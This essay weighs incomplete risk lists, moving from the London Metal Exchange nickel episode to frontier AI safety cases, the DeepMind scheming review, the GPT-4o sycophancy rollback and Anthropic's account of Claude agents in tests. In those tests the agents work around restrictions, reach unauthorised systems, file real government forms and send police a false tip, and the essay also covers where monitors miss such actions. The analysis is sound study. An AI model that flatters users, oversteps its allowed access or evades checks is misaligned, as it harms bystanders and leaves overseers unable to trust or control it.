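Both courts found for the LME. They reviewed whether its decision was lawful, which is an easier test to meet than whether it was the best one available, and the High Court accepted that other approaches might also have been rational. The judges gave weight to the urgency and to the exchange's expertise.

Elliott argued that the LME could cancel trades only when its systems malfunctioned, and only under a published policy. The Court of Appeal held that the regulation Elliott relied on covered algorithmic trading, but Elliott had traded in the inter-office market, where members agree deals by telephone or message. If the LME's power to cancel trades were that narrow, it would have been unable to prevent a catastrophe.

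The appeal judges corrected the High Court on some points. Elliott's agreement to the rulebook did not weaken its legal protection, and a court, not the exchange, decides what a fair procedure requires. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) reports that the judges also found Elliott's unmatched trades to be property, but still held the LME's decision to cancel to be fair and proportionate. The law firm Linklaters explains in *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* that the property finding did not help Elliott because its rights had been subject to the LME's power to cancel from the start. Legally, any sale on the exchange could therefore be completed or cancelled, but the traders' profit calculations assumed completion.

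### The controls that staff switched off

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British exchanges, investigated how the price had risen so far before anyone senior intervened. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) focuses on the LME's price bands, which reject orders too far from a reference price. Narrow bands guarded mainly against typing errors and malfunctioning algorithms. Wider bands were supposed to restrain sudden moves of any kind, and until 7 March they had never blocked a trade in any metal.

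When the wider band for nickel began to block trades on Monday, staff raised its maximum width from $2,350 to $6,000. Early on Tuesday the Hong Kong team, usually two people, switched off both sets of bands because the system could not suspend only the narrow ones. Traders were calling to say their orders were genuine, and the team thought its main job was to let genuine orders through. The LME had trained them to look for errors and technical faults, and their list of things that could go wrong did not include a squeeze made up entirely of deliberate trades.

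The staff on duty sent routine emails about the price to mailboxes that nobody read at night. They could have telephoned a manager in London, but no one had told them to do so when the price rose. Senior managers did not learn about the suspended price bands until around 9 March.

In January 2021, outside reviewers warned the LME that its price bands would do little to restrain a volatile market. The LME replied that the reviewers had overlooked its wider bands, which its own manuals barely mentioned. That October, an internal report noted that staff had been suspending the bands in tin and copper and that this exposed the market to mistaken orders, but it did not mention the risk from intentional ones.

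Opinions differ on how much the bands mattered. The High Court found that switching them off had no real effect, since a trader could confirm an order by telephone and have it accepted. It relied on evidence from the LME's chief operating officer and acknowledged that Oliver Wyman had taken a different view. The FCA later found that the price rose faster than it could have if the bands had been working as designed. The FCA's finding is more persuasive about speed. The price rose 44% in the 24 minutes before the peak, and even a short delay for each order would have given managers more time. But the bands could not have removed the short positions, and the FCA considered the interaction between private contracts and the exchange the largest cause of the volatility.

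The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. It was the regulator's first enforcement action against a UK exchange, and the LME accepted the findings.

### What changed afterwards

The LME introduced daily price limits before it reopened the nickel market on 16 March, as Mining Technology reported, and later improved the way it sets them. With a limit, the largest possible daily price move is known in advance. Under a hypothetical limit of 15% a day, nickel could have risen on 8 March from $48,078 to at most $55,290. At $600 million for each $1,000, the margin call would have been about $4.3 billion, and the price would have needed four days to reach $80,000. Short holders would have had more time to find money. But they might have been unable to buy at any permitted price, and private contracts could have kept trading above the limit.

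Reporting private positions addresses the cause more directly. Oliver Wyman recommended that members notify the LME when a client's position passes a set size or the client misses a significant margin call, according to the South China Morning Post's *HKEX-owned London Metal Exchange should tighten rules, prevent further market distortions*. The LME now requires weekly reports of private positions, and the FCA has issued its own rules on the risks that such positions pose to exchanges. A weekly report could miss most of a squeeze that lasts from Friday to Tuesday, but the 2022 positions had built up long before March, so it would still have exposed them if somebody had added up each company's holdings across all the members it traded through.

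The Bank of England appointed an outside reviewer to examine LME Clear's governance and risk management. Higher margins and a larger default fund would help the clearing house survive defaults like those it feared on 8 March, and might therefore make it less likely to cancel trades, but they would not help traders whose sales it had already cancelled.

The LME still has the power to cancel trades. The Court of Appeal held that it needs no published policy on when it will use that power in a disorderly market, and thought it might be undesirable to define exceptional circumstances in advance. Traders can now add cancellation to their scenario lists, but they have to guess what would trigger it. The firm in the example can protect itself more simply by making both trades on the LME on the same morning, so that a cancellation removes both.

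## A safety case built on a list: the argument that a model cannot do serious cyber harm

An AI developer has to argue that its list of harms is complete before it releases a model, and so before the model has caused any losses. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks and marked where it assumes a complete list. It is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, even without safeguards. Developers relied largely on arguments of this kind in 2024. The strongest models are now too good at hacking for this argument to apply to them, but the template still shows clearly how a safety case of this form works.

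### From a broad claim to a test score

The template is a tree of claims. The top claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and each level below replaces a claim with narrower ones until a test can settle them.

1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques, and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, an amateur with some technical training uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water systems.
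3. Evaluators choose tasks to stand in for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
4. They choose how to run the tests. The AI model can work alone, work with hints from a person, or assist human volunteers.
5. They compare the results with those of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. If the AI model cannot raise the amateur to that level, this branch of the argument holds.

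Some of these steps break a claim into parts, and they fail if a part is missing. Others replace an untestable claim with a testable one, and they fail if the test is a poor proxy for the original claim.

Under the template, the developer can test only the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak for the simplest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that AI systems acquire skills in roughly the same order as people. If a system could do an expert's tasks but not an amateur's, these tests would miss its expert skills.

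Nobody can write tests for novel attacks in advance, so the template instead has the developer promise to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

### Seven lists

Every split in the tree comes with a side claim that the parts cover the whole, or that the developer chose them adequately.

| What the developer splits | Parts | Support for completeness |
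|---|---|---|
| All risks from the model | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and others | Outside assessors, hazard analysis |
| Cyberattacks | Conventional, novel | None |
| Conventional attacks | Individual risk models | Outside experts' risk modelling or review |
| One risk model | Finding weaknesses, exploiting them | Checks on the quality of the tasks |
| Quality of the tasks | Choice of tasks, pass marks | None |
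| Ways of testing | Model alone, with hints, with volunteers | Expert input |
| Reasons a score may be too low | Weak effort by evaluators, deliberate underperformance by the model | None |

For three of the seven, the template explicitly leaves the claim as an assumption without evidence. It also calls the uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

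Small doubts about each list add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 95% sure that each of four lists is complete: the types of attack, the risk models, the tasks and the ways of testing. If the four judgements are independent, the chance that all four lists are complete is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

With all seven lists, the developer's confidence falls to about 70%. The developer would have to be about 98.7% sure of each of four lists to be 95% sure of all four.

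Whether the gaps are independent matters less than one might expect. If they always occurred together, for instance because one team with one blind spot wrote every list, the chance that all four lists were complete would be 95%. If they never occurred together, it would be 80%. If they were independent, it would be close to 80%.

The yearly risk from a gap in the list is the 19% chance that an item is missing multiplied by the chance that the missing item would cause serious harm that year. If it would do so in one year out of a thousand, the gap adds about 1.9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. That is nearly twice the combined bound of 1 in 10,000 for the ten listed scenarios in the earlier hypothetical safety case. Goemans and colleagues give no such figures. They chose a qualitative threshold because a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve, but they recommend research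 on attaching probabilities to the claims.

### Inability arguments since 2024

Another early sketch, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), built an inability argument from a list of capability "red lines" and evidence that the system crosses none of them. Such an argument is easy to support while a model scores far below every line, but becomes difficult near a line, where the tests can no longer show which side the model is on.

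Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out dangerous capabilities involving biological and other weapons, as it had for earlier models (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). OpenAI took a similar position on cyberattacks in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold, but it applied the corresponding safeguards because it could not rule that out.

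Once a developer stops arguing that a model cannot do serious cyber harm, the safety case has to show that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing it. That argument needs its own list of ways someone could get around the safeguards.

### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. A digital signature lets a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16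 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Halving a key's strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each extra bit doubles the number of steps in an attack. Cutting a hypothetical 128-bit strength to 64 bits reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users. It also does not refute the cyber template, because a model capable of making it would very probably also have failed the template's ordinary tests. The discovery is still useful for checking the list, because we can ask whether a developer following the template in 2024 would have included the discovery of new cryptographic weaknesses.

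The template defines vulnerability discovery as finding flaws in a "computer system, network, application, or protocol". Read literally, that includes finding a flaw in a signature scheme such as HAWK, which could count as part of a protocol. But the template's example tasks all involve software, such as identifying the file that contains a flaw. Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles that the template suggests drawing on, does include cryptography, but the person who sets such a puzzle already knows the weakness, whereas HAWK's designers and reviewers did not know about the one in their scheme.

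The attack would also have exceeded the budgets of the template's four least skilled attackers, who can each spend up to $1,000. The next attacker with a stated budget is a moderately resourced nation state, which spends up to $1–10 million on an operation. A test of the amateur's branch, limited to the amateur's budget, would have stopped at about a hundredth of the cost of the HAWK work.

Other published risk models start from attacks that someone has already described. Among those that Touzet and colleagues survey, one study takes representative attack scenarios and measures how much easier AI makes the hardest steps. In another, experts estimate how likely attackers are to complete a given step with help from an AI model of known ability. Both methods can show that a listed step has become easier, but neither is designed to find a missing step. Neither description mentions breaking a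 cryptographic scheme.

HAWK also shows a gap between conventional and novel attacks, which Goemans and colleagues treat as opposites that should together cover every attack. Their glossary defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities for unknown attack methods. An attack that broke a signature scheme with known kinds of mathematics would fit neither definition, because the techniques are well understood but attackers seldom use them. The developer can close the gap by defining "novel" as every attack that is not conventional. The novel category then works like Kaplan and Garrick's "other", and the developer's plans to monitor and respond have to cover all of it.

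Those plans would have helped little if HAWK had been in wide use and a criminal had found the weakness first. A forged signature passes every check that a genuine one passes, so victims might not notice for a long time. Anyone monitoring customers' use of the AI model would see many hours of mathematics, which is also what honest research looks like. Taking the model offline would not help either, because the attack works without the model once it is written down. CME's trigger for negative oil prices had the same timing problem. The template acknowledges that harm may arrive faster than a developer can respond, but leaves the remedy to a fuller safety case.

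Breaking HAWK therefore fell within the template's broadest definition, but the template's tests did not cover it. Interactive Brokers had a similar problem in April 2020, when its staff knew that oil prices could go negative but its software still rejected negative prices. To cover HAWK, the developer would have needed another risk model, not a higher pass mark on the software puzzles.

### Writing down the reasons an argument might fail

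Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a "defeater". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, a record of an AI model finding a weakness in power-grid software would rebut the claim that the model cannot find such weaknesses. Learning that evaluators had forgotten to give the model its usual software tools would undercut that claim.

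Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A safety case written this way still consists of claims, arguments and evidence, with side claims that justify each step. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that the search is meant to reduce confirmation bias and can include whole counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion.

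According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must either refute each potential defeater with evidence or accept it as a residual doubt. Until it has done this for all of them, the case is incomplete and does not support its top claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement, and the damage it could do to the argument. Because the card records these assumptions, it can prompt a later reviewer to reopen a dismissed doubt when circumstances change.

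With this method, people can record only the doubts they think of, but these can include the general doubt that a list is incomplete. That doubt undercuts the side claim that supports a split, so the developer has to either defend how it compiled the list or openly accept the doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to leave no *credible* doubt that could change its conclusion. Deciding which doubts are credible takes as much judgement as deciding which scenarios are "plausible" under the rules for clearing houses.

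### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that such a model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests support the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

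*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately at first, to avoid copying one another's doubts. Then they checked its logic, looked up the literature it cited, brainstormed routes to severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases.

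The reviewers list 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted. Some concern the 11 tests of situational awareness that the case relies on. Nine of them check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The Bank of England's multiplied scenarios were similar, since they all lay on one line. The reviewers also found that the tests examine the language model alone, while the deployed system includes memory, software tools, monitors and people. A model that cannot work out where it is running could still get that information from its instructions.

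The doubts about missing hazards are more fundamental. DeepMind considered three threats, in which the model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers found no argument that these three were complete, and no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis. They looked for ways the model could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness, and described several. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, and the assistant changes the settings of a live service. A colleague approves the change without spotting the danger, and a cascade of failures takes down cloud computing for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. This could happen even if DeepMind's test results for Gemini were entirely correct.

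The reviewers cite two human errors to show that severe harm does not require stealth. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths.

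The top claim of DeepMind's paper is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". That includes accidents that don't involve scheming, though much of the paper restricts the argument to harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately. A developer can narrow the claim to match the list, but accidents would then need another safety case.

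It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but it may have been mainly research, in which case the reviewers held it to a standard it was not meant to meet. They praise it as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

The reviewers brainstormed their list and developed only four routes in detail. They name six kinds of severe outcome, including attacks on infrastructure and disruption of the financial system. They do not list broken cryptography, which could lead to several of the six. Anthropic published the attack on HAWK three months after the date on their paper. A second list by different people can reveal gaps in the first, as this one did, but this one is also incomplete.

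The review also covers when a safety case should expire. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers point out that during those months the company would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, such as planning and awareness of its surroundings, because these also make an AI system more useful. They recommend triggers for a new assessment, such as a jump in capability or a wider deployment.

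### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases of this kind, including the cyber template, use a name from older industries but leave out much of the practice. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are one check among many. The argument in the AI versions is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because evaluators could not get it to do anything dangerous.

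They object that the template goes straight from evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. Monitoring shows that a developer might learn of a new attack. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the developer also has to argue that it would learn in time and that its response would work, and HAWK shows how hard that could be.

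A developer could address weapons knowledge, one of the two hazards in the case study, by examining the training data, then training the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adding more training for requests that still get through. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, like cutting a system off from the internet, may also prevent some harms that nobody listed.

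Feakins and colleagues also question how authors decide which harms are large enough to list. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves open whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal is a hazard when the expected damage falls below the threshold. A developer who sorts hazards by size before analysing them may dismiss some too early, which reverse stress tests are meant to prevent in clearing houses.

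Goemans and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. They say that some of the template's claims could prove false, and they do not present it as a guarantee of safety. They intend it to make explicit an argument that developers were already making implicitly whenever they released a model after testing it. Once the argument is written down, people can dispute particular steps. This is a strong reply. Feakins and colleagues could single out one claim because the template had stated it, and Barrett and colleagues could challenge DeepMind's list of threats because DeepMind had published it.

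According to Touzet and colleagues, the engineer Nancy Leveson warns that a compelling safety case can hide a range of failures that nobody has examined. She thinks people who write safety cases would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. Counter-cases follow that advice, at least when their writers do not depend on the product's release.

The two views can be reconciled if exposing an assumption obliges somebody to act on it. Readers can see that three of the cyber template's seven lists have no evidence of completeness, but the template doesn't require anyone to do anything about it. Under Assurance 2.0, each gap would leave the case incomplete until the developer either resolved the doubt or accepted it as a residual risk.

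## Two AI episodes that pre-release checks did not anticipate

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a planned update to ChatGPT was slightly off, but none of the company's measurements supported them. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In July 2026, during a test at Anthropic, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real murder, and nobody noticed for more than two months.

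The two episodes are evidence about the kinds of checks that developers would use to support a safety case. They don't refute a complete formal safety case, because neither company had presented one that ruled out what happened. OpenAI relied on a series of separate checks. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the nearest thing to a safety case, argues that the company's models pose no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. A false tip in a spam folder falls far short of that risk.

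### How the update became flattering

To update a model, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data.

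In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives OpenAI's early assessment that changes that had looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer for quality and for user approval, then mixes the two. A frank answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the total scores are

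frank: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If w starts at 10% and each of three changes adds 15 percentage points, one change brings it to 25% and two bring it to 40%, so training still favours the frank answer. All three bring it to 55%, and training then favours the flattering answer.

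Testing each change separately would miss this, but OpenAI also evaluates the combined model before launch, so it had a chance to find the problem.

### The checks and the decision to launch

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
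| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

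OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to launch, given good numbers but a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was misleading because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win users' approval, then used their approval as evidence that the training had gone well. In the example above, a test that counted only approval would have scored the frank answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9, making the fault look like an improvement. Testing more users would have increased OpenAI's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

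The safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, but a flattering model can also harm someone who has no bad intentions. OpenAI reported that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which it said raised mental health concerns. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery that does little damage in feedback on a poem can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

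The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Nobody has reliably estimated the harm. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. He thought the update had made this much worse but noted that it had begun before the update, and said he would love to know how often it happened.

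### What OpenAI added

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

Letting test results block a launch may matter more than adding the new tests. OpenAI already evaluated its models for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. A sycophancy score used the same way might not have stopped the April update.

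There is little public evidence of how well the changes have worked. OpenAI published both accounts within days of the rollback, so they contain commitments but no results. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* identified areas that might need further scrutiny, prompted by a New York Times article about users sent "spiraling" by conversations with chatbots. The best evidence would be an update that OpenAI blocked for sycophancy, but outsiders might never hear about it.

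OpenAI also conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. This is realistic, but it makes the public part of the test, as it did with GPT-4o, where the users who revealed the fault were also exposed to it.

### The false tip

Anthropic's tests affected people who were not its users. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), the company described four categories of behaviour. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data meant for authorised or paying users, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

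Anthropic did not name the organisations. For one set of cases, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports 20 incomplete visa applications sent to the US State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

The Philadelphia case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and one page asked for information about an unsolved homicide. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

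Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions listed bad outcomes, and a false murder tip was covered only if it counted as "destructive", so the safety of the test depended on how Claude interpreted that word. A rule that let Claude read pages but send nothing would not have needed a complete list of harmful submissions.

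Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Persistence does not explain the Philadelphia tip well, since nothing seems to have been blocking Claude.

### Eighty-one days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
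| 18 July | Claude submits the tip, and the police website's records mark it as spam |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three other incidents, all from cybersecurity tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth cybersecurity incident |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of notification. OpenAI recognised its problem in about two days, with hundreds of millions of people using the product, whereas in Philadelphia the only people who could have complained did not know the tip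 existed.

During those 72 days Anthropic was searching its records for other incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. A fourth case turned up in transcripts the scan had missed. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. They found no further case of similar or worse severity.

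That result is consistent with the later discovery of the tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe. But a search for unauthorised access is poorly suited to finding a false statement on a public form. Web addresses are normal in a test that uses live webpages, so whether reviewers notice anything depends on what they have been told to look for.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time monitor with a similar limit. It blocks a model that tries to break out of a test environment or "unexpectedly obtains internet access", but internet access was expected in the Philadelphia test.

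### "Minimal real-world impact"

Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". This was true in Philadelphia, where the police found the tip marked as spam and the website had never forwarded it to them. The tip included no name or phone number, so investigators could have done little with it anyway.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators trying to find answers. According to Cross, the White House's AI task force responded to the October disclosures by demanding that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their AI agents.

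These judgements are partly about different things, since the police were objecting to what could have happened and to learning of it so late, while Anthropic was describing the actual outcome. The spam label limited the damage in this case, but it is weak evidence that a filter would catch a similar message sent through another website's form, so a risk estimate has to include the cases in which the message gets through.

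Anthropic also called the behaviour "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. That judgement concerns what the behaviour reveals about the model and its security, but a model with no hostile aim can still waste a week of a detective's time.

### When a test causes the harm

A safety case for release usually treats testing as measurement. Evaluators run the model, record what it does, and use the results to decide whether to release it. On this view, a dangerous result is partly good news, because someone found the problem before release.

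This works only if the model's actions stay inside the test. A clearing house can calculate what happens if oil falls by 17% without moving the oil price, and it rehearses defaults with imaginary positions. A model that fills in forms on live websites has real effects during the test. That is closer to LME Clear's margin calls of March 2022, which helped push the nickel price higher.

Suppose a harmful action occurs independently in a fraction q of test runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, evaluators need n runs, where

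1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.95.

For small q, n is about 3/q, so the expected number of harmful actions in n runs, n × q, is about 3. The evaluators need about 30,000 runs if one run in 10,000 goes wrong, and about three million if one in a million does. On live systems, a test large enough to find a rare harm reliably will cause it about three times on average, however rare it is.

Evaluators can do better by stopping the test at the first occurrence, provided they notice it immediately. If they take 72 days to notice, they may have finished the whole test long before then.

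The UK's AISI saw a much higher rate when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag puzzle on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, a standard practice in its cybersecurity tests that it has since ended.

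Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents in July and September. In each, evaluators had intended to keep Claude offline and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released products. Evaluators have a good reason to leave these safeguards off, since they want to know what the model can do. But without them, a test run connected to the internet can be more dangerous than a customer's session.

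A safety case for customer use after release covers none of this harm, even if it bounds deployment risk perfectly, because the harm happens during testing, before the developer decides whether to release. To cover it, the developer would need a separate argument for the tests themselves, with its own list of who could be hurt.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This removes the most direct way for a test to reach a stranger's website. But offline tests resemble real use less closely, because customers use Claude on the live web. A fault that appears only there may now surface first in a customer's session, where Anthropic has less control over what happens next.

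### Unlisted, unmeasured or judged minor

OpenAI had listed sycophancy before the update. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first account links to a section labelled "avoid_sycophancy" in the Model Spec version dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the rollout.

Flattery is best described as an outcome that OpenAI listed but did not measure. OpenAI had a written principle against it but no pre-launch test of whether the model followed that principle. Interactive Brokers had been in the same position with negative oil prices in April 2020. It is also partly right to say that OpenAI judged the problem minor, because its rules did not let personality faults block a launch and it overrode the testers who were uneasy. OpenAI had not listed how the consequences of flattery would change as more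 people brought ChatGPT their personal troubles.

Anthropic's lists came close to covering the behaviour in its October report. Its May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 already included safety tests of models that operate computers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found "restriction circumvention" in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and "clearly dishonest behaviors" in fewer than 0.0002%.

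For the cases in which Claude worked around a restriction, the third reading is therefore the most convincing: Anthropic had listed the behaviour, measured it in at least one model and found it rare. But a rate just below 0.01% still means almost 100 cases per million outputs. The figures are also for a different model from the one that wrote to the police. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, they give a scenario and its likelihood but not its consequence, which depends on whether the model is working in a sealed test or on a government website.

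It is harder to say whether the false tip was on the list. It was arguably there as a type of behaviour, since "clearly dishonest behaviors" covers it in a broad sense. Anthropic has also described, on its Alignment Science Blog, agents that alter records, hide code changes, mislabel transcripts or coach a human stand-in. None of those examples involves an agent sending false information to an outside authority during a routine task, and the list seems not to have included such a tip as a way for an evaluation to harm a bystander.

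Making the existing checks stricter would not have prevented either outcome. If OpenAI had demanded a higher approval score in its A/B test, the flattering model would have had an even better chance of passing. If Anthropic had enforced its five prohibitions more strictly, Claude could still have submitted the form.

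## Can the risk of unlisted outcomes be given a number?

Kaplan and Garrick thought analysts could use evidence to estimate u, the probability of serious harm through an unlisted outcome. Statisticians can use a method Alan Turing devised to break German codes to estimate how often new kinds of event will appear. Economists and philosophers have studied how people should change their probabilities after learning of an outcome they had never considered. Engineers take a blunter approach and set aside part of the permitted risk for "something else".

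### Trials without a failure

Suppose evaluators run an AI model n times and see no serious failure. If the runs are independent, they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure if the failure rate were above about 3/n. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about one failure per 1,000 runs.

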